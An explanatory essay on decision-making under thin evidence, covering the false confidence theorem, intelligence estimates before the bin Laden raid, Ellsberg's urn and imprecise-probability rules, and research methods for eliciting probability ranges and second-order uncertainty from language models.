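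The *false confidence theorem* generalises this to any ordinary method that turns data into a smooth probability distribution over an unknown quantity. Whatever the quantity's true value, there is a false claim about it to which the method will give at least 99 per cent probability in at least 95 per cent of possible data sets. The same holds for other percentages below 100. The proof uses a region around the true value so small that the distribution can put only a little probability in it. The false claim that the value lies outside this region therefore gets nearly all the probability.

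The theorem affects some claims that people care about, such as whether satellites will collide, because the small region around the truth can be the collision itself. In other cases it is harmless. If a table is exactly 120 centimetres long, nobody minds a method that assigns a very high probability to its length not being within a billionth of a centimetre of 120. *Fiducial inference viewed through a possibility-theoretic inferential model lens* (2023) reports that most statisticians have dismissed the theorem, apparently because they doubt that it affects any claims that matter.

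Carmichael and Williams (2018) give another case in *An exposition of the false confidence theorem*. A statistician estimates the ratio of two averages from 100 noisy measurements of each. The true ratio was 10, yet in more than 80 per cent of simulated data sets the calculation gave a probability of 5 per cent or less that the ratio was between 6 and 14. Both averages were tiny compared with the noise, so the data contained very little information about the ratio.

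### What the critics answer

Bayesians reply that the low collision probability may be right. Most pairs of satellites never collide, so someone who knows almost nothing about a pair should expect a miss. Suppose 1 in 10,000 encounters with poor tracking ends in a collision. An analyst who says "at least 99.5 per cent safe" about 100,000 of them will be right about 99,990 and wrong about all ten collisions. The theorem applies to those ten because it holds the truth fixed and considers what she would have said given different data, while calibration is measured over all 100,000. Both describe her performance correctly, and an operator who wants to detect collisions has reason to care about the ten.

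This defence needs a prior that matches how often collisions happen. *Calibrating Bayesian Inference* (2025) treats false confidence as a result of using the wrong prior, and *A possibility-theoretic solution to Basu's Bayesian–frequentist via media* (2023), which takes the theorem seriously, agrees that the problem disappears if the prior probabilities are real. The standard satellite calculation instead treats all positions in a plane as equally plausible beforehand. Because a plane has far more area at large distances than at small ones, this prior strongly favours the satellites being far apart.

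Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, also blame this step. They work out the uncertainty about the distance directly, from how often the measurements would mislead. In their example, a collision occurs if the distance is under 2. The true distance is 1.99 and the measured distance is 5, with an error of 2.5. The usual method assigns slightly less than 5 per cent to a collision, while theirs assigns 22 per cent. Across repeated data sets, their method wrongly reports more than 95 per cent confidence in a miss only about 5 per cent of the time.

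In *Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!*, Martin, Balch and Ferson (2021) accept that this may work for satellites, where the only question is whether the distance falls below a limit. But it fails for other claims. If the true distance is 2, the false claim that it is either under 1.5 or over 2.5 still tends to get high confidence. Avoiding this problem for every claim requires some form of imprecise probability, according to *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?* (2024). Imprecision alone is not enough, though, since Martin and colleagues mention a model with lower and upper probabilities that has the same fault.

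Balch and colleagues propose drawing a region around each satellite's estimated position that would contain the true one in, say, 95 per cent of cases, and moving a satellite whenever the regions overlap. This limits how often a real collision goes undetected, but it requires action far more often. *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for "Dilution Region" Events* (Hejduk, Snow and Newman) applies a version of the rule to past encounters of twelve NASA spacecraft. One day before closest approach, the rule would have required action in 335 cases, compared with 33 under the usual threshold of 1 in 10,000. *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric* (Hejduk and Snow, 2024) reports later data for spacecraft at altitudes of 600 to 800 kilometres, with about 75 alarms a year for each spacecraft, compared with about one under the usual threshold.

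NASA's analysts accept that poor data can hide a collision. Hejduk and colleagues compare a diluted probability to knowing only that two cars are somewhere in a large car park. The cars are probably not next to each other, but nobody has confirmed that they are apart. The programme therefore treats a low probability as "safe" if the tracking is good and as "no conclusion" if it is poor. It does not require a manoeuvre in either case, because manoeuvres carry risks and operators already accept the danger from debris too small to track.

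## Whether thin evidence should change a decision

Suppose someone offers you £1 if the next toss lands heads, and lets you choose between the well-tested coin and the barely tested one. Under *expected-utility theory*, the standard account of rational choice, it makes no difference which you pick. A rational person multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results, and takes the action with the highest total. Both coins have a 50 per cent chance of heads, so a bet on one toss of either coin is worth 50p, however wide the forecaster's curve is.

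### The case for a single number

Friedman and Zeckhauser apply the same reasoning to ranges. Suppose some analysts put the chance that a fugitive is in a certain house at 40 per cent and others put it at 80, and you find the two views equally plausible. This is like drawing a marble from one of two urns chosen at random, one with 40 red marbles in a hundred and the other with 80. The chance of red is ½ × 40 + ½ × 80, or 60 per cent. If you find the higher estimate twice as credible, this is like having two urns with 80 red marbles and one with 40, and the chance is 67 per cent.

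On this view, an analyst who gives a range implies a single number, whether or not she means to. If no part of the range is more plausible than the rest, that number is the midpoint, so "50 to 70 per cent" and "20 to 100 per cent" both imply 60 per cent.

If an analyst adjusted her probabilities out of caution, she would lower the probability that the fugitive is in the house but raise the probability of a terrorist attack, so readers could not interpret either figure without knowing what she was afraid of. Friedman and Zeckhauser recommend that decision-makers apply their caution to the outcomes instead, for instance by counting a failed raid as a heavy loss.

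The equal weighting is the step most open to dispute. If you pick one of two urns at random, each has an even chance of being the one you picked, but nobody chose between the two groups of analysts at random. Defenders of imprecise probabilities deny that having no idea which group is right means each has an even chance of being right.

### The search for bin Laden

The fugitive in Friedman and Zeckhauser's argument is Osama bin Laden. American intelligence officers had followed a man they took to be his former courier to a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. In August 2010 Tom Donilon, the deputy national security adviser, told President Obama that the CIA thought it might have found something, according to Mark Bowden's account, excerpted in Hot Air's *The hunt for "Geronimo"* (2012).

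That autumn Obama asked for other ways of finding out who lived there. Some produced useful information, but none identified the occupants. By the following spring the question had come up in roughly 40 intelligence reviews, and officials still disagreed widely. At a meeting in March 2011, the head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the chance that bin Laden was there at 95 per cent. Michael Morell, then a senior CIA official, said 60. Most people seemed to put it at about 80, and some put it as low as 40 or even 30. Emptywheel (2011), a blog, quotes a similar account by the journalist Bob Woodward, in which several assessments ranged from 60 to 80 per cent and Michael Leiter, head of the National Counterterrorism Center, put the chance at about 40.

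Obama complained that the discussion offered "not more certainty but more confusion", and settled on 50/50. The average of the four estimates (40, 60, 80 and 95 per cent) is 69 per cent, so he seems to have given the low ones extra weight. Friedman and Zeckhauser think the low estimates deserved less weight, because the lowest came from a "red team" told to be sceptical.

Morell said that the officials were all looking at the same material and differed because of their past experience. Counterterrorism officials had seen a run of successes and trusted their methods. Morell had worked on the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons, and he told Bowden that the case that Iraq had those weapons had been "much stronger" than the case that bin Laden was in Abbottabad, as Reason's *Osama Bin Laden Raid Launched Amidst Debate, Thin Evidence* reports.

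Averaging estimates goes wrong when they are based on different evidence. In another of Friedman and Zeckhauser's examples, two analysts both start with a 5 per cent chance that a country will attack its neighbour. One learns of secret arms imports and moves to 30 per cent, while the other learns of unannounced air force exercises and moves to 40 per cent. The average is 35 per cent, but if the two discoveries are independent signs of an attack, someone who knew of both should put the chance at about 84 per cent.

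Friedman and Zeckhauser recommend giving a single probability and a single statement of responsiveness. This would have spared President Obama some confusion, but it might also have hidden a useful disagreement. In their later article, they describe how Obama asked Morell why his figure was so much lower than the team leader's, which he would have had no reason to ask if he had been given a single figure of 69 per cent. Morell thought the discussion that followed was important in framing the president's choice.

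Different probabilities did not have to lead to different advice. In the passage from Bowden that Longreads reproduces, Morell, who put the probability that bin Laden was in the compound at 60 per cent, supported a raid, as did CIA director Leon Panetta and several others. American forces killed bin Laden there in May 2011. His presence doesn't show that 95 per cent was the right estimate, since events with a well-founded probability of 60 per cent also happen more often than not.

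### When waiting is worth more than acting

The government could hope to learn less in spring than it could in autumn. By April it had used up the feasible ways of watching the compound, and every week of delay gave the occupants another chance to notice the surveillance or leave. Friedman and Zeckhauser describe the estimate as having become less responsive to new information, and they think that change decided the timing of the raid.

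Responsiveness matters even to someone who fully accepts expected-utility theory. Suppose an action gains 100 if a claim is true and loses 100 if it is false, while doing nothing yields 0. If the probability that the claim is true is 0.6, acting now is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100, or 20. Now suppose a test would settle whether the claim is true. There is a 60 per cent chance that you will learn it is true, act and gain 100. Otherwise you will do nothing and get 0. Waiting for the test is therefore worth 60, before subtracting any losses from testing and waiting.

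So two people can both say 60 per cent and be right to do different things. If no more evidence will come in for one of them, that person should act, while the other, who can still run a test, should do so if it costs less than 40.

Real investigations seldom settle everything. Friedman and Zeckhauser invented three forecasts that analysts might have given Obama in April 2011, each starting from 70 per cent. With the payoffs above, acting at once is worth 40 in each case. The last column shows the largest chance of losing the opportunity that would be worth accepting for a month's delay.

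| Where the 70% estimate may be in a month | Value of waiting | Acceptable chance of losing the opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, 70% or 80%, equally likely | 40 | None |
| 80% (a 75% chance), 50% (20%) or 0% (5%) | 45 | 11% |
| 100% (a 35% chance), 70% (50%) or 0% (15%) | 55 | 27% |

If you would act whether the estimate was 60, 70 or 80 per cent, waiting for more evidence has no extra value, even though the estimate will probably move. Information has value only if it might change what you do. An analyst who reports only that her estimate "could shift by ten points" therefore leaves out whether that shift would take it past the threshold for acting, which the reader needs to know.

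### Ellsberg's urn

Suppose now that nobody can learn anything more. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg, later famous for leaking the Pentagon Papers, described choices in which many people still care how good the evidence is. The version that EconPort presents uses an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Somebody draws one ball, and each bet pays $100 or nothing:

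| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 | 0 to 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 | 1/3 to 1 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

People commonly prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, and also prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". Both times they choose the bet with the known chance. But no single probability for black fits both choices. The first choice implies that black's chance is below red's, which is 1/3. The second implies that the chance of "red or yellow" is below the 2/3 chance of "black or yellow", so black's chance must be above 1/3. A dislike of risk can't explain the pattern, because every bet has the same two payoffs.

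Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that many reasonable people choose this way deliberately rather than by mistake, and that a simple rule describes their choices. Hill (2018), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, describes a doctor who thinks each of two patients has a two in three chance of a disease that calls for an invasive treatment. One patient's tests all support that figure, while the other's contradict one another. Hill asks whether it would be unreasonable for the doctor to be more cautious with the second patient.

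An orthodox theorist can partly agree with the doctor, because contradictory tests often mean that another test would help, which is a reason to wait. The two sides disagree about the case only if no further test is possible and the doctor must treat both patients now or not at all.

Critics of the choices people make in Ellsberg's puzzle argue from a simpler version of it. People prefer to bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black marbles over one with an unknown mix, whichever colour wins the prize. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that this seems to imply that red and black both have less than an even chance in the unknown urn, which is impossible. Anyone who dislikes the ambiguity can also remove it by tossing a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on, which makes the chance of winning exactly one half, whatever the mix. But this works only for people who can choose their colour, and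 a doctor cannot choose which disease a treatment will work against.

In *The ambiguity aversion literature*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that if Ellsberg's choices are rational, it can also be rational to let irrelevant past costs influence a decision, or to avoid information, and most economists would call that absurd. It is also unclear how strongly people dislike ambiguity. In *How Much Ambiguity Aversion*, Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve measured the odds at which people became indifferent between bets with known and unknown probabilities, and the aversion appeared "only as a secondary phenomenon".

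### Rules for choosing with a range

Someone who expresses a probability as a range still has to decide how to act on it. Suppose an action gains 100 if it succeeds and loses 100 if it fails, and its probability of success is between 40 and 80 per cent. Its expected value is then between −20 and 60, while doing nothing is worth 0.

Under *maximin expected utility*, a decision-maker chooses the action whose lowest expected value is highest. Here that means doing nothing, which has a value of 0, because the lowest expected value of acting is −20. With a range of 55 to 65 per cent, the lowest expected value of acting would be 10, so the decision-maker would act. The midpoint of both ranges is 60 per cent, so under this rule the quality of the evidence changes the decision. The rule also reproduces the choices in Ellsberg's urn, where the lowest chance of drawing black is zero.

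*Interval dominance* is much less demanding, because it rules out an action only if its best expected value is below another action's worst. With a range of 40 to 80 per cent, it permits both acting and doing nothing, since the expected value of acting runs from −20 to 60 and the value of doing nothing is 0. It can even permit an action that is certain to be worse. If somebody offered a second version of the same gamble with a bonus of 5, its expected value would run from −15 to 65. Interval dominance would still permit the first version because the two ranges overlap, although the second is better whatever the probability. The stricter unanimity rule compares the two actions at each probability, so it would rule out the first version.

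Maximin has the opposite fault of ignoring everything but the worst case. A common compromise is to take a weighted average of the worst and best values. If both get equal weight, the gamble is worth 20, the same as it is at 60 per cent. If the worst gets three-quarters of the weight, the gamble is worth 0. The person choosing has to set the weight, because the evidence doesn't determine how cautious to be.

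None of these rules amounts to "if in doubt, do nothing". Suppose the chance of a flood is between 5 and 40 per cent, staying put costs 100 if the flood comes, and evacuating costs 25 either way. At the midpoint of 22.5 per cent, staying has the lower expected cost, 22.5 against 25. But at 40 per cent its expected cost rises to 40, so evacuating is the maximin choice.

### More confidence for higher stakes

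Oddly, multiplying every gain and loss by the same number doesn't change what any of these rules recommends. The same is true of expected-utility theory. In *Climate Change Assessments*, Bradley, Helgeson and Hill compare boarding a bus without a ticket to building a nuclear plant near a town. Both have a small, imprecise probability of a bad outcome, but the plant's gains and losses might be 100,000 times larger. It does not seem foolish to be more careful about the plant.

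Hill's remedy is to require more confidence in a probability before relying on it when the stakes are higher. Instead of one probability range, a person has several nested ranges, with the least confidence in the narrowest and the most in the widest. The stakes determine which range she uses, and she then applies a rule such as maximin to it.

Suppose a bus passenger is fairly confident that her chance of being caught without a ticket is at most 2 per cent, and highly confident that it is at most 5 per cent. She gains 2 if she gets away with it and loses 60 if she is caught. The expected value of riding without a ticket is 0.76 if the chance is 2 per cent and −1.10 if it is 5 per cent. With only a bus fare and a fine at stake, she can use the narrower range and ride. If she were deciding whether to build a plant, with the same probabilities but payoffs 100,000 times larger, she should use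 the wider range and not build it.

Hill shows that a person whose odds depend on the stakes need not accept a set of bets on which she is certain to lose. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, at least 10 of them black and at least 20 white. If a bet on black pays $1 million, she might buy it for at most $100,000 and sell it for no less than $800,000. If it pays $1, she might be willing to pay more than 10 cents. She avoids a sure loss in both cases. She does give up the principle that the odds she accepts must be the same at every stake, but it is hard to see why rationality should require that.

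The rule suits climate reports because it requires only a ranking of confidence levels, not a number for each. The climate panel's fifth assessment found, with medium confidence, that a doubling of carbon dioxide had at most a 10 per cent chance of warming the world by more than 6°C. As an illustration, Bradley and colleagues construct a set of distributions consistent with the panel's findings, in which the upper limit on that chance rises to 20 per cent at high confidence. If the panel were to publish both figures, a council planning a footpath could use 10 per cent and one planning a city's flood defences could use 20.

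They recommend that the panel report on the same question at more than one confidence level where it can. An author who gives only one level has in effect chosen how cautious the reader should be, and that choice depends on values rather than climate science. In Hill's scheme, scientists provide the nested ranges, and decision-makers judge the stakes and decide how cautious to be.

Others doubt that this would work in practice. *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* argues that the panel could not implement a related model coherently, and that the model might mislead readers. Bradley and colleagues themselves note that one team's "high confidence" may not match another's. They also quote the philosopher John Broome, who would keep using expected value for climate policy and do his best with rough probabilities. Hill's rule requires more, since somebody has to produce several ranges instead of one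 rough number.

### Elga's two bets

Adam Elga thinks that all such rules face a dilemma. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010), he imagines someone whose probability for rain tomorrow is a range of 10 to 80 per cent. She hears in advance that she will get two offers, one immediately after the other:

- *Bet A*: she loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it does not.
- *Bet B*: she wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it does not.

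Taking both bets guarantees her $5. At a probability p, bet A is worth 15 − 25p dollars and bet B is worth 25p − 10. Bet A is favourable below 60 per cent and bet B above 40, so anyone with a single probability will want at least one of them. But if her probability ranges from 10 to 80 per cent, bet A is worth anything from −$5 to $12.50 and bet B anything from −$7.50 to $10. A permissive rule such as interval dominance then lets her refuse each bet in turn and miss the sure $5.

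She could avoid this by always betting as if the probability were the midpoint, 45 per cent. Elga replies that this defeats the purpose of having a range. If her evidence is too vague to support a probability of exactly 45 per cent, it is also too vague to make a ticket that pays $100 if it rains worth exactly $45.

If refusing bet A commits her to accepting bet B by changing her beliefs, then choosing to wear a raincoat should also make her more confident of rain. If it commits her because she has made a plan, Elga asks why the plan should matter, since she cares only about money and bet B has the same possible payoffs whether or not she refused bet A a minute earlier.

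The main reply concerns that last step. After refusing bet A, she can still secure a bet on rain but no longer the sure $5, and a defender of ranges may say that she should be judged on her whole strategy. Chandler argues in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that Elga has not made his case. In *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance*, Lennertz develops Sarah Moss's suggestion that a person with a range must identify with one precise probability when she acts. Lennertz takes this to mean accepting a probability for the decision, much as a lawyer can accept a client's innocence for a trial without believing in it.

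Elga (2012) also withdrew part of the argument in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, conceding that someone who follows maximin and thinks ahead will take both bets. She accepts bet A because she foresees that she would then accept bet B, turning a possible loss into a sure gain of $5, whereas if she refused bet A she would also refuse bet B and end up with nothing.

But maximin sometimes requires people to pay to avoid information, as with White's painted coin. Suppose you can bet on heads, winning $15 or losing $10. Before you see the coin, heads has a probability of 50 per cent and the bet is worth $2.50. Once you see which side is up, your range for heads widens to 0 to 100 per cent, the worst case is a loss of $10, and you refuse the bet. If you expect this, you should be willing to pay up to $2.50 not to look. This seems to me worse than anything Elga's original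 argument showed, and it counts against using maximin as a general rule.

### Answering, searching, asking or declining

An AI assistant faces the same kinds of choice whenever it can do something other than answer. Suppose an agent that manages a company's files is told to delete a folder if nobody uses it, and it estimates a 90 per cent chance that nobody does. Deleting an unused folder gains 10 units of value, and deleting one that somebody needs loses 1,000.

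| Choice | What the agent needs to know |
|---|---|
| Act or answer now | The probability, and the reliability of the evidence if it must justify a harm |
| Search further | Responsiveness to a search it can make |
| Ask the user | Responsiveness to something the user knows |
| Decline | Whether acting is still unjustified after any worthwhile search or question |

The agent needs the probability and the payoffs to make the immediate choice. At 90 per cent, deleting the folder has an expected value of 9 − 100, or −91, and the probability would have to exceed 99 per cent for deletion to be worthwhile. If the agent could archive the folder instead, the loss from a mistake might be only 20, and 90 per cent would be enough.

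Whether to search depends on responsiveness. If the access log shows that nobody has opened the folder for five years, the probability might rise to 99.5 per cent, and deletion would be worth about 5. If the company keeps no such log, a long search through other files may only use up time. The agent's user could not tell from "low confidence" which of these situations the agent was in.

The agent should ask the user when she knows the missing fact and searching would not reveal it. For example, the legal department may have told her to keep the folder, or she may have meant only her own team when she said "nobody uses it".

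Reliability matters when the agent has to justify an action that harms somebody. Friedman and Zeckhauser observe that many people object to policies that impose harm without concrete evidence, as in the debate over racial profiling by the police. Suppose an agent screening insurance claims gives one a 90 per cent chance of being fraudulent, only because most claims from the same garage have been. In an expected-value calculation, that 90 per cent counts the same as one based on a forged receipt. But a customer who appeals a refusal can reasonably ask what the company knows about her own claim. Disagreement among competent reviewers raises a similar problem, which is why many courts convict only if the jury is unanimous.

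How cautious the agent should be is a separate question, which Hill's rule leaves to the company or the user. The agent could report that the chance of fraud is 85 to 95 per cent at medium confidence and 60 to 97 per cent at high confidence. The company could then let the agent query a claim based on the first range but refuse one only based on the second. A model that chose the range without saying so would be making a value judgement that its user could not see.

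Declining is right when acting looks bad on the evidence and neither searching nor asking a question would help enough. But an agent can decline too often. If it considers each request separately and declines whenever some probability in its range implies a loss, it would turn down both of Elga's bets.

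## Getting both statements out of a language model

Before an agent or its user can use a range of probabilities to make a decision, someone has to get that range from the model. Yang and colleagues prompt the model to state first how it divides its belief among the possible answers, and then how firm that division is. Other researchers estimate similar quantities from repeated answers, a model's internal activity, or disagreement among several versions of a model.

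The usual method is to ask the model for one probability that its answer is correct. In tests by Yang and colleagues, that number barely separated ambiguous questions from clear ones. It also did not rise as a model was given more examples of a task and made fewer mistakes.

### Prices, then ranges

For an open question, the model first lists every answer that could be correct under some reasonable reading. For each answer, the next prompt asks for the most the model would pay for a ticket that pays $1 if that answer is right. This follows the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who defined probabilities as fair betting prices. The prices have to add up to $1, because a buyer whose prices came to $1.10 would pay that much for a full set of tickets that returns only $1. A short program adds up the prices and repeats the request if the total is wrong.

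Yang and colleagues then calculate their first-order figure, the entropy of the prices, which measures how evenly the model has spread them. It is 0 if one answer gets the whole dollar and highest if every answer gets the same price.

Three methods can elicit second-order uncertainty from a language model. The simplest prompts the model for two probabilities per answer, the smallest plausible one and the largest defensible one. The lower probabilities must add up to at most 1 and the upper ones to at least 1, so that an ordinary set of probabilities can fit inside the ranges. The second method builds a credal set from the probabilities that several models give, or that one model gives when prompted several times. The third prompts the model for *possibility scores*, from 0 for impossible to 1 for fully plausible. These scores have no required total, so two rival answers can both score 1.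 The model also scores the possibility that the right answer is not on the list.

For one answer, the second-order figure is the upper probability minus the lower. For several answers, the exact measure is the widest such gap for any group of them. The number of groups doubles with every answer added, so Yang and colleagues use a shortcut that is never smaller than the exact value:

second-order uncertainty ≈ 1 − (sum of the lower probabilities)

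The lower probabilities add up to the share of belief that the model has firmly placed, and the formula counts whatever is left over.

Suppose a user asks when a town's railway bridge opened, and the model lists three years. The table compares a model that has read all the surviving records, which conflict, with one that has only a vague memory.

| Answer | Betting price | Range after reading the records | Range from a vague memory |
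|---|---|---|---|
| 1911 | $0.50 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.20 to 0.80 |
| 1912 | $0.30 | 0.25 to 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| 1921 | $0.20 | 0.15 to 0.25 | 0.05 to 0.50 |
| Sum of lower probabilities | | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| Second-order figure | | 0.15 | 0.65 |

Both models give the same prices, so the entropy is 1.49 bits for both, close to the maximum of 1.58 for three answers. The models differ only in their ranges. The exact second-order values are 0.10 and 0.60, the widths of the ranges for 1911. With possibility scores, the figure is the second-highest score divided by the highest. If the years scored 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, it would be 0.67.

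The shortcut works only if the model lists every possible answer. Suppose a model assigns the three years probabilities of exactly 50, 20 and 30 per cent but omits the third from its list. The lower probabilities then add up to 0.70, and the formula gives a second-order uncertainty of 0.30 instead of 0. The possibility prompt guards against this by scoring "a different answer" separately.

### A puzzle with separate dials for noise and evidence

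Yang and colleagues checked that the two figures measure different things by building a puzzle in which they could vary noise and evidence independently. They gave GPT-5 mini pairs of words and asked it to work out the rule that turned the first into the second. The rule replaced each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so that CAT became PNG, and then rotated the letters by one position. To add noise, they put some output letters in lower case at random. They ignored case when marking, so each word had several correct answers but the rule stayed the same. To add evidence about the rule, they gave the model more examples.

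The researchers used 80 examples and raised the chance of a lower-case letter in steps from 0 to 50 per cent. The entropy of the betting prices and the uncertainty implied by the ordinary single number both rose steadily. The second-order figures stayed largely flat, though the possibility scores moved somewhat. The researchers then fixed the noise at 25 per cent and varied the number of examples. The model's ranges narrowed roughly in step with its error rate, while the ordinary single number still implied too much uncertainty.

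So the ranges responded to evidence and changed little with noise, as a second-order measure should. But extra examples also made the model more accurate, so the puzzle can't show whether the ranges narrowed because the model had more evidence or because its answers were better.

### Real questions

Yang and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both now several releases old, on 200 questions from each of three collections, and repeated each test five times. They scored the methods by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the uncertainties, so a model that gave 98 per cent confidence to every right answer and 97 per cent to every wrong one would score 1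 despite being badly overconfident.

These results are for questions with a single correct answer. MMLU-Pro is multiple-choice, and the other two collections contain open-ended factual questions.

| Method | GPT-5, MMLU-Pro | GPT-5, MAQA | GPT-5, AmbigQA | Gemini, MMLU-Pro | Gemini, MAQA | Gemini, AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary single number | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
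| Top answer of four | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Ranges | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Five runs compared | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Possibility scores | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

For GPT-5, asking for ranges was not clearly better than asking for one number, because the differences were no larger than the variation between repetitions. An older prompt, which asks for the four most likely answers and uses the probability of the first, did slightly better than ranges on the multiple-choice questions. Ranges helped Gemini more, adding 0.04 to 0.05 on every collection. Comparing five runs worked best for GPT-5, but for Gemini it did worse than asking for one number on the AmbigQA questions.

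The case for the new prompts is stronger when questions are ambiguous. The betting prices separated ambiguous questions from clear ones better than any other method in the comparison. Asking the model directly how likely a question was to be ambiguous worked less well on MAQA, perhaps because that prompt does not lead the model to consider the rival answers.

For questions that might be both ambiguous and beyond the model's knowledge, Yang and colleagues multiplied the first-order figure by the second-order one. The product predicted errors better than the older methods. But it combines the two figures into one, so a user who saw only the product could not tell whether to rephrase the question or look for a better source.

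Asking for a range or a possibility score takes about as much computation as the ordinary prompt. Comparing five runs takes more because the model has to answer five times.

### Ambiguity is not thin evidence

None of this yet gives a likelihood and a level of analytic confidence, because Yang and colleagues use "first-order uncertainty" mainly for ambiguity in the question. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*. The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model with the credits of both films has excellent evidence, but it should still split its probability between the two names.

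| Question, and what the model has | First-order, as Yang and colleagues define it | Second-order, as they define it | Probability | Analytic confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The snake's voice, no film named; the credits of both films | High | Low | Near 100% once the user names a film | High |
| The snake's voice in the 1967 film; a half-remembered name | None | High | Perhaps 60% | Low |
| Whether the top card of a shuffled deck is a diamond | High | Low | 25% | High |

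The second row shows the mismatch best. An analyst would report 60 per cent with low confidence, but under their definition all of that model's doubt is second-order, because the question has only one correct answer. The betting prompt also departs slightly from the definition. A model that partly remembers a name would offer about $0.60 for Holloway and $0.40 for the rest, so the entropy would be well above zero even though the question is perfectly clear.

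To get the separate statements of likelihood and confidence that an intelligence agency wants, a developer would first have to settle what the question means, either by asking the user or by stating one reading. The developer would also have to remove the betting prompt's instruction to allow for different readings. The price of the claim could then serve as its probability, without the need for entropy.

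The ranges need a bigger change. A wide range does not show its own cause, and a model might give one only because the prompt seems to call for it. The prompt would have to ask for the grounds as well, and somebody would have to check that the range narrows when those grounds improve. An answer might then read:

> Assuming you mean the 1967 film, there is a 60 per cent chance that it was Sterling Holloway. I have low confidence in the evidence because it is from memory and I have not confirmed it with a source.

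Ambiguity would still matter, but as a separate problem that the model should deal with first. Models often fail to detect it. According to *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), models can settle on one reading of an underspecified question and answer with apparent assurance, with lower uncertainty scores than on questions they get wrong. A model that knows only the 2016 film may never come up with Holloway, and its betting prices would then make the question look clear. Tang and colleagues therefore distinguish the answers a question allows from those a particular model knows, and found that even the strongest model they tested knew well short of all the allowed answers.

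### Answers to clarified questions

Instead of asking the model about its uncertainty, a researcher can clarify the question in several ways and watch how the answers change. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, have one model write the clarifications and another answer each version ten times. They group the answers by meaning and split the total entropy in two:

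total = disagreement between clarifications + average spread within each one

Suppose the clarifications of the snake question name the 1967 and 2016 films. If the model always answers Holloway for the first and Johansson for the second, the pooled answers are split evenly and have 1 bit of entropy. The answers don't vary once the film is specified, so all of that entropy comes from the question's ambiguity. If the model instead gives each name half the time whichever film is specified, the pooled entropy is again 1 bit, but all of it remains after clarification and so comes from the model's lack of knowledge.

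When GPT-4 wrote the clarifications and GPT-3.5 answered, disagreement among the answers detected ambiguous AmbigQA questions with an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.55 for asking the model directly. Using clarifications from the human-made dataset raised the AUROC to 0.90, so the weak step is generating the right clarifications. On instructions that Hou and colleagues designed to be plainly ambiguous, the AUROC was 0.81 with generated clarifications and 0.97 with clarifications from the dataset.

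*From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) shows that the answers can also mislead, since they depend on what the model knows as well as on whether the question is ambiguous. A model that knows only the 2016 film may answer "Johansson" to both clarified questions, so the disagreement disappears. Conversely, two rewordings with the same meaning may draw different answers, which makes a clear question look ambiguous. Nahum and colleagues ignore the answers and measure only how many distinct meanings the clarifications have and how evenly the clarifications are spread across them. Across three collections, this used between 4 and 26 times fewer output tokens and raised the average AUROC from 0.61 to 0.63, which is still not far above guessing.

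Tang and colleagues keep the answers but test each one. The model lists possible answers, writes a clarified question for each, and then answers that question several times. An answer stays on the list only if the model reliably gives it again. A developer can then have the model answer if one remains, ask the user if there are several, and abstain if there are none.

Clarification sampling is a good first step towards a likelihood because it separates out the doubt that comes from the wording, but it does not rate the evidence. Hou and colleagues warn that the remaining spread in the answers counts as missing knowledge only if ambiguity is the only source of irreducible uncertainty. If a user asks how a fair coin will land, clarifying the question does not help, and the model may answer "heads" half the time. The method would then report 1 bit of missing knowledge, although no further knowledge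 would improve the prediction.

It also hasn't detected errors especially well. When Yang and colleagues tested it with GPT-5 on unambiguous AmbigQA questions, it scored 0.58, against 0.78 for the ordinary single number, and cost more than twice as much as their ranges.

### Internal activity

Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, looked for the distinction inside the model. After the words "Vänern is the largest lake in", only one continuation is right, so a model that spreads its probability over several continuations lacks knowledge. After "Vänern is", many continuations are natural, and more knowledge would not narrow them to one.

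For most text, nobody can tell which case applies, so Ahdritz and colleagues used a larger model as a stand-in for the truth. If the small model was uncertain about the next word and the large one was sure, they counted the small model's uncertainty as missing knowledge. They then trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the small model's internal activity, to predict which words the large model would be sure about. They compared only words for which the small model was similarly uncertain, so its spread of probabilities could not reveal the answer.

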